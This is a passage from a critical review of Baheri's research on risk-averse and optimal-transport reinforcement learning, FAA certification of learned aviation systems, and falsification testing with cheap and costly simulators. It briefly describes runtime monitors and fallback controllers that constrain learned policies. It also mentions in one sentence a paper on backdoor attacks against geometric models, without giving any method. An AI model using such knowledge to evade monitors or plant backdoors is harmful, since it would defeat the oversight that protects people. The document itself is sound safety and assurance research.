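Over 500 episodes and five random seeds, the program hit obstacles 30 percent less often than standard Q-learning and settled on a stable policy about 150 episodes sooner. It also had a higher total return, but Shahrooei and Baheri point out that the bonus is never negative and raises the return by itself.

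The 30 percent gain is also hard to attribute to optimal transport. Their program had a map of the dangerous cells and standard Q-learning did not, so some of the gain may come from the map alone. A fairer comparison would have been Q-learning with a simple penalty for cells beside obstacles. The test also used a single small grid, and the method would be hard to scale up because the algorithm computes a new transport plan after every episode. A plan for 225 cells has about 50,000 entries, and one for 10,000 cells has 100 million.

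Zhu and colleagues call the method soft because it shifts a program away from risk without forbidding anything. They credit it with practical safety gains on small discrete tasks but warn that a poor safety map can push learning in the wrong direction. Researchers in this field still often use small tests, but some now aim to eliminate safety violations. *Safety-Focused Reinforcement Learning Using Risk-Sensitive Coupled Control* (2026) reports a violation probability of exactly zero in a gridworld and a car task for an algorithm that can also choose emergency actions.

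### Risk without a map

The next method does not use the map. *Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Shahrooei and Baheri, 2025) bases risk on how the program's own estimates change as it learns. In each state, the method turns the current Q values into one distribution over the actions, and the target values that the next update would move them toward into another. The Wasserstein distance between the two measures how unsettled the state is. Each action gets a risk score U based on how much probability the transport plan moves into or out of it, and the program chooses the action with the highest Q − βU. In the paper's worked example, one action has a Q of 0.4 and a U of 0.62, and another has a Q of 0.3 and a U of 0.37. With β at 0.5, the program chooses the second action, which scores about 0.11, compared with 0.09 for the first.

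They compared this with Q-learning and with SARSA, a close relative of Q-learning that updates its estimates using the action it will take next. In the cliff task, failure means going over the edge. In the rover task, it means hitting an obstacle that the rover cannot see directly, and there they compared only with a variant of SARSA.

| Task | SARSA: failures | Q-learning: failures | Risk-averse method: failures |
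|---|---|---|---|
| Cliff, low uncertainty | 72.7 | 61.5 | 21.7 |
| Cliff, high uncertainty | 196.9 | 77.6 | 30.1 |
| Larger cliff, high uncertainty | 523.6 | 362.7 | 196.5 |
| Rover, low uncertainty | 2,806 | – | 2,663 |
| Rover, high uncertainty | 9,039 | – | 8,948 |
| Larger rover map, high uncertainty | 30,027 | – | 30,027 |

The cliff results are better than the paper's summary of them. For the table's first row, the text gives reductions of 35 percent against SARSA and 30 percent against Q-learning, but the table's figures work out to 70 and 65 percent. The rover results are much weaker. The method avoided at most 5 percent of collisions, and none on the larger map. Shahrooei and Baheri explain that when different situations look alike to the program, its value estimates and risk scores become unreliable. Cars and aircraft often cannot observe every hazard directly either, so this limit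 matters more for real use than the success at the cliff.

Zhu and colleagues call the score a detector of unstable values, which is different from a measure of danger. An action that always leads over the cliff soon settles at a very low value, so little raises its score, and the program avoids it because of the ordinary penalty. The paper's theorem, that a large enough β reduces the time spent in risky states, assumes that dangerous actions build up high scores.

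### Training stability, exploration and reward inference

Baheri's other recent papers on optimal transport are not about safety. *Wasserstein Adaptive Value Estimation for Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (Baheri, Shahrooei and Salgarkar, 2025) presents WAVE, a method meant to make training more stable. In actor-critic learning, a critic network estimates values and an actor network chooses actions. WAVE penalizes the critic when its value estimates shift too far from one round to the next, and relaxes the penalty as performance improves. On a robot navigation task, its average reward was about 25 percent higher than that of TD3, a standard actor-critic algorithm. The proof of convergence assumes that the loss is strongly convex (bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point), and Baheri and colleagues acknowledge that this may not hold for neural networks.

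*Wasserstein Barycenter Soft Actor-Critic* (Shahrooei and Baheri, 2025) addressed exploration by training a cautious actor and an optimistic one and blending their policies into a Wasserstein barycenter, a kind of average distribution. If the cautious actor favors a setting near 0 and the optimistic one a setting near 10, an equal blend produces settings around 5. Training starts with the cautious policy and gives the optimistic one more weight over time. The method had the highest average return on three of four simulated walking and running tasks.

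The optimistic actor favors actions whose value is uncertain, while the risk-averse method of the same year penalizes uncertainty. Optimism makes sense in a simulator, where trying an uncertain action does little harm and may turn out well, but risk aversion makes more sense on a real machine, which the action may break.

A third group of papers concerns inferring a reward from demonstrations. *Can Optimal Transport Improve Federated Inverse Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), by Millard and Baheri, uses a Wasserstein barycenter to combine rewards inferred by separate programs. A 2023 paper by Baheri used the Wasserstein distance to measure how widely the rewards consistent with the same behavior differ. Zhu and colleagues caution that the result depends heavily on how one represents a reward as a distribution. They also say that Baheri's 2024 paper with Kochenderfer, on optimal transport for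 several programs learning together, discusses the idea's potential at a high level.

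## Testing and certifying systems that contain learned components

In civil aviation, a regulator decides whether a system that contains a trained policy is safe enough to use. Baheri's FAA project, which began in 2021, was about the evidence needed for that decision.

### The FAA project and its framework

Miller and Uphold quoted Baheri's complaint that AI methods "do not fit within existing FAA certification guidelines". He said that current policies rely on extensive testing and were not written with learning-based systems in mind. In his view, these systems differ because people cannot readily explain their decisions and because the environments they will encounter are uncertain. He pointed to an Airbus project in which a commercial aircraft had used image recognition to taxi, take off and land by itself.

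Conventional certification emphasizes traceability as well as testing, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation*. An inspector can trace a requirement, such as a minimum height, to the lines of code that enforce it. Neural networks are hard to certify this way because they have no such lines.

*A Verification Framework for Certifying Learning-Based Safety-Critical Aviation Systems* (Baheri, Ren and colleagues, 2022) divides verification into two stages. Before deployment, engineers test the learned component in simulators with different levels of detail. During operation, monitors watch the component and safety guards limit what it can do. Some monitors use reachability analysis, which computes the states an aircraft could soon reach and checks whether any are dangerous, while others use statistical methods. The framework's modules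 depend little on one another, so separate teams can develop them with their own tools, which suited a project divided between West Virginia, Honeywell and George Washington University.

The second stage follows an older pattern in control engineering, which *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating mission-critical engineering, traces to the Simplex architecture of 2001. In that architecture, a simple, verified controller takes over whenever a more capable but unverified one nears the edge of its safe range. The regulator then mainly needs to trust the switch and the backup controller, which engineers can verify by conventional means. Statistical monitors are harder to trust. *GURU* cites evidence that a model's estimates of its own uncertainty get worse when conditions differ from the training data, which is when a monitor is most needed.

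### FAA policy in 2026

The FAA has since come closer to Baheri's view, but the rules are unfinished. Its 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* describes systems that learn their behavior as a new challenge, but gives no dates for any milestone (Weitering, 2024, *FAA Issues First Artificial Intelligence Roadmap*). The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), by contrast, expects fully autonomous airliners around 2050.

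In a briefing on the roadmap, the FAA (2024) listed among its principles using existing regulation as much as possible and proceeding in small steps. That seems to contradict Baheri, but the agency also accepts, on its *Technical Discipline* page on machine learning, that assurance of such systems "cannot rely on traditional aviation design assurance". *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a final report on work done between 2021 and 2024, goes further and recommends new standards and certification processes specific to AI.

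By August 2026 both the FAA and EASA had issued initial guidance on certifying AI, according to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026). A joint standard from two industry bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, was still in development in November. The FAA has also sponsored work on alternatives, including one in which Paul, Prince and colleagues, most of them at GE, base the safety case on "Overarching Properties", which an applicant must show a system has, whatever process produced it. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who work for two helicopter makers and an avionics company, describe the American and European policies as complementary but still different. Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that EASA is now moving toward separate requirements for each area of aviation.

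### Turning a requirement into a score

The FAA contract also helped pay for Baheri's papers on falsification, which develop the testing stage. A falsification program needs a requirement expressed as a number, called the robustness score. This is the same kind of safety margin Yifru and Baheri used for their speed limit, and a negative score again means that the run violated the requirement.

One requirement in the papers is that a car on a highway with merging traffic must stay at least 5 meters from the nearest car in its lane. The score for a run is the smallest gap in meters, minus 5. Suppose the smallest gaps in three simulated runs are 12, 5.8 and 3.5 meters. The scores are then 7, 0.8 and −1.5, and the third run is a counterexample. The scores also show that the second run came close to failing, which a pass-or-fail test would not show, so the program should try more conditions like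 it.

In that task the program could vary nine conditions: the starting speeds of five cars and the positions of four of them. It looks for

e* = argmin ρ(e)

where e is a set of conditions and ρ(e) the resulting score. Bayesian optimization does the searching. The program treats the policy as a black box, so it needs no access to the network inside.

A requirement with several parts gets the lowest of their scores, since breaking any part breaks the whole requirement. A simulated moon lander, for example, must stay within 0.1 units of the center line, tilt less than 45 degrees (0.79 radians) and rotate slower than 0.2 radians per second. If its margins on these limits are 0.06, 0.49 and −0.05, the score is −0.05. The choice of units affects which margin is lowest. The position margin can never exceed 0.1, so unless someone rescales the numbers, tilt has no effect on the score that guides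 the search until the lander is within about 6 degrees of its tilt limit.

### Combining cheap and costly simulators

A detailed simulator may take a long time over each run, and a search needs many runs. Shahrooei and colleagues therefore let the program choose a simulator as well as the conditions. They link the scores from a cheap and a costly simulator by

ρ_high(e) = η ρ_low(e) + g(e)

where η is a constant that the program estimates and g is a correction that varies with the conditions. The correction is itself a Gaussian process, so the program can predict it where it has no costly run. Suppose η is 0.8 and the cheap simulator gives a comfortable score of 2. If the correction for those conditions is −1.9, the predicted score on the costly simulator is 0.8 × 2 − 1.9 = −0.3, a failure that the cheap simulator alone would have missed.

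The program chooses the next run by estimating how much each possible run would reduce uncertainty about where the lowest score lies, then dividing by the computation the run requires. Suppose a run on the slower simulator takes 5 units of computation and would remove 0.6 units of uncertainty, while a run on the faster one takes 1 unit and would remove 0.2. Their ratings are 0.12 and 0.2, so the program picks the faster run. It switches to the slower simulator once further runs on the faster one would remove little uncertainty.

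They tested the method on learned controllers for three tasks, which were balancing a pole on a cart, driving an underpowered car up a hill and landing a moon lander. They compared it with random search and with ordinary Bayesian optimization that used only the high-fidelity simulator. One version of the low-fidelity simulator added noise to the sensor readings, and the other rounded them to two decimal places. The table gives the average lowest score found, and a lower score means a worse failure.

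| Task | Both simulators (noisy) | Both simulators (rounded) | Costly simulator only | Random search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart and pole | −0.102 | −0.102 | −0.099 | −0.098 |
| Hill climb | −0.054 | −0.054 | −0.051 | −0.042 |
| Moon lander | −0.362 | −0.492 | −0.551 | −0.291 |

The combined method used 10 to 24 percent fewer runs of the resource-intensive simulator. It found slightly more severe failures than that simulator alone in two tasks, but clearly milder ones in the moon lander task.

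In his 2023 article in *AI Magazine*, Baheri described the result as computational savings of up to 24 percent, which overstates it. The number of high-fidelity runs fell by 24 percent, but low-fidelity runs replaced them. If a high-fidelity run takes five times as much computation as a low-fidelity one, as was assumed, the saving is about 19 percent. But adding noise to a simulator or rounding its output does not make it five times faster.

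Failures were also very easy to find. On the cart and pole, Shahrooei and colleagues say that 20 runs are enough to find 20 counterexamples. One likely reason is that the test could disturb the cart's position by up to 2 units, while the requirement allowed it to move only 1 unit from the center. Random search did almost as well there as the other methods. A certified aircraft should fail very rarely, and these tests do not show how well the method finds rare failures.

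### Adding a third simulator

In the follow-up, Shahrooei and colleagues dropped the hill climb, added three driving tasks and introduced a simulator of intermediate detail. They also replaced the assumed costs of the simulators with measured ones, multiplying the ratio of their running times by a measure of how similar their outputs were. If one simulator takes ten times as long as another and the similarity is 0.9, the cost ratio is 9. This discourages the program from using a fast simulator that behaves very differently from the slower one, but it means that "cost" no longer measures computing time alone.

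The table shows how much less computation each confirmed counterexample took than with ordinary Bayesian optimization on the compute-intensive simulator. The ranges cover the versions with two and three simulators.

| Task | Cost ratio, costliest to cheapest | Saving per counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Cart and pole | 20.8 | 32–50% |
| Moon lander | 4.5 | 65–69% |
| Highway | 14.5 | 18–26% |
| Merging | 2.6 | 3–58% |
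| Roundabout | 27.2 | 61–70% |

Using a simulator that needed far less computation did not guarantee a large saving. The least demanding highway simulator needed about a fifteenth as much computation as the best one, yet the method saved at most 26 percent. The difference between the moon lander's simulators was much smaller, but the less demanding one behaved enough like the other that most of its counterexamples were real.

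The third simulator made the counterexamples more reliable on the cart and pole and in the roundabout, but not on the highway. For the merging task, the paper reports the 58 percent saving for the three-simulator version and only 3 percent for the two-simulator version, but these figures are probably swapped. The three-simulator version did half its runs on the most compute-intensive simulator, compared with 8 percent for the two-simulator version, and the paper's own discussion says the three-simulator version used about as much compute as running that simulator alone.

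Baheri's method uses less computation per counterexample, but for the same number of runs, it found fewer real failures than the high-fidelity simulator alone in every task except the moon lander. TuRBO, another method that uses only the high-fidelity simulator, found the most in three of the five tasks. It concentrates on a region around the worst failure so far, enlarging the region when the search succeeds and shrinking it when it doesn't. An engineer with a fixed budget might choose Baheri's method, but one who mainly wants to find as many failures as possible has reason to use TuRBO.

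The term "fidelity" is also doubtful in several of these tasks. In the merging and roundabout tasks, the high-fidelity simulator has more aggressive drivers, and in the cart and pole task it pushes the cart with twice the force. These changes make the tasks harder, but the study did not compare any simulator with a real road or machine, so there is no evidence that the harder versions are more realistic.

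### Learning where to search, and tuning the simulator

Baheri and a coauthor also tried reinforcement learning in place of Bayesian optimization. In a 2022 gridworld experiment, an adversary learned to intercept the program under test. Such adversaries tend to repeat a known failure instead of looking for others. Their algorithm therefore counted how often it had sampled each situation, treated rarely sampled ones as unknown, and passed what it learned in both directions between simulators. They compared the number of samples it needed with the number needed when learning on a single simulator, but only in a gridworld, which is far simpler than a car or an aircraft.

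In both lines of work, the simulators stay fixed. *Joint Falsification and Fidelity Settings Optimization for Validation of Safety-Critical Systems* (Baheri and Kochenderfer, 2023) proposed improving the low-fidelity simulator during the search for failures. An inner loop looks for failures under the current settings, and an outer loop then adjusts the settings to reduce the average squared difference between the two simulators' predicted paths. For example, if a braking car stops 3 meters short of an obstacle in the high-fidelity simulator and 6 meters short in the low-fidelity one, the outer loop might lower the low-fidelity simulator's tire grip.

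In principle, this would make the low-fidelity simulator most accurate near failures, where accuracy matters most. The paper's outer-loop formula does not ensure this, because it sums the differences over sampled tasks without giving extra weight to the failures the inner loop found.

The paper has six theorems and no experiments, and the theorems give limited support. The first theorem is that the score changes smoothly with the conditions, but its proof assumes this. The third is that the score changes smoothly with the simulator's settings, but its proof cites the first theorem, which holds those settings fixed. The second is that the search reaches an optimal solution, but its proof assumes only that each loop reaches a stationary point, which may be only a local optimum.

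The smoothness assumption is doubtful for driving. A slightly higher starting speed can make a policy change lanes instead of braking, and the score may then jump. In their follow-up, Shahrooei and colleagues acknowledge that robustness scores are not continuous functions, and they list the linear link between simulators as one of the method's limitations.

### When a search finds no failure

A counterexample shows that a system can break its requirement, at least in the simulator. Finding none does not show that the system is safe, because the search may have missed a failure or the simulator may not model its cause. The second problem is worse with low-fidelity simulators. Engineers can check a false alarm by repeating the run on a more accurate simulator, but when the low-fidelity simulator misses a failure, they have no failing run to repeat.

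Guided search also does not bound the failure rate the way random testing can. After 3,000 random runs without a failure, an engineer can say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000 under the tested conditions. Runs chosen by an optimizer don't support that conclusion because they are not a random sample. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* lists what EASA wants from applicants, including measurable bounds on how well a model generalizes and evidence of stable behavior across all the conditions it should handle. Falsification can help test behavior in unusual conditions, but it does not produce the bounds on generalization.

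Baheri accepts that falsification cannot prove a system safe. In the *AI Magazine* article, he says that proving a system is always safe can be extremely complex or even impossible. He proposes combining falsification to identify possible failures, formal verification to examine them mathematically, and real-world tests of the most critical cases. He also suggests feeding real-world data into the simulations and using digital twins, which are detailed virtual copies of physical systems kept up to date with live data.

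Real-world tests would expose errors in the simulator, but the proposed order does not fully answer the objection. It applies formal verification to failures the search has already found, while the objection concerns conditions where the search found none. Verification would be more useful there if it could handle those conditions. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* reports that formal methods can give strong guarantees for selected properties of neural networks, but that nobody has used them to check a whole policy across every possible input. The flight monitors in Baheri's 2022 framework address missed failures better, because they can catch dangerous situations that no one found in testing.

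### Symmetry-aware systems for defense

Baheri has a 2026 grant from the National Security Agency's cybersecurity program to apply this work to symmetry-aware AI systems. According to RIT, the project will develop tools for assuring the safety of these systems and will benchmark geometric AI in safety-critical autonomous systems. The project also includes red-teaming, or deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses.

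In machine learning, a symmetry-aware model is usually one whose designers have built in how its output should respond when its input is rotated, shifted or reflected. For a rotation R, such a model f satisfies

f(Rx) = R f(x)

or, if the answer should stay the same, f(Rx) = f(x). If a drone sees an obstacle to the north and the model steers it east, then turning the whole scene by 90 degrees turns the steering command by 90 degrees as well. The model does not have to learn each direction separately, so it can need less training data.

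If the drone's motion and the safety requirement are symmetric too, a test result in one direction applies to every direction, so a single counterexample means a failure in all of them. Real conditions often break the symmetry. For example, a steady wind from the west makes flying north different from flying east, and a model whose only input is the positions of obstacles cannot account for the wind.

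The broader term "geometric AI" also covers models that represent data in curved spaces. Baheri (2025) reported in *Geometry-Aware Backdoor Attacks* that the geometry itself can create security weaknesses in such models.
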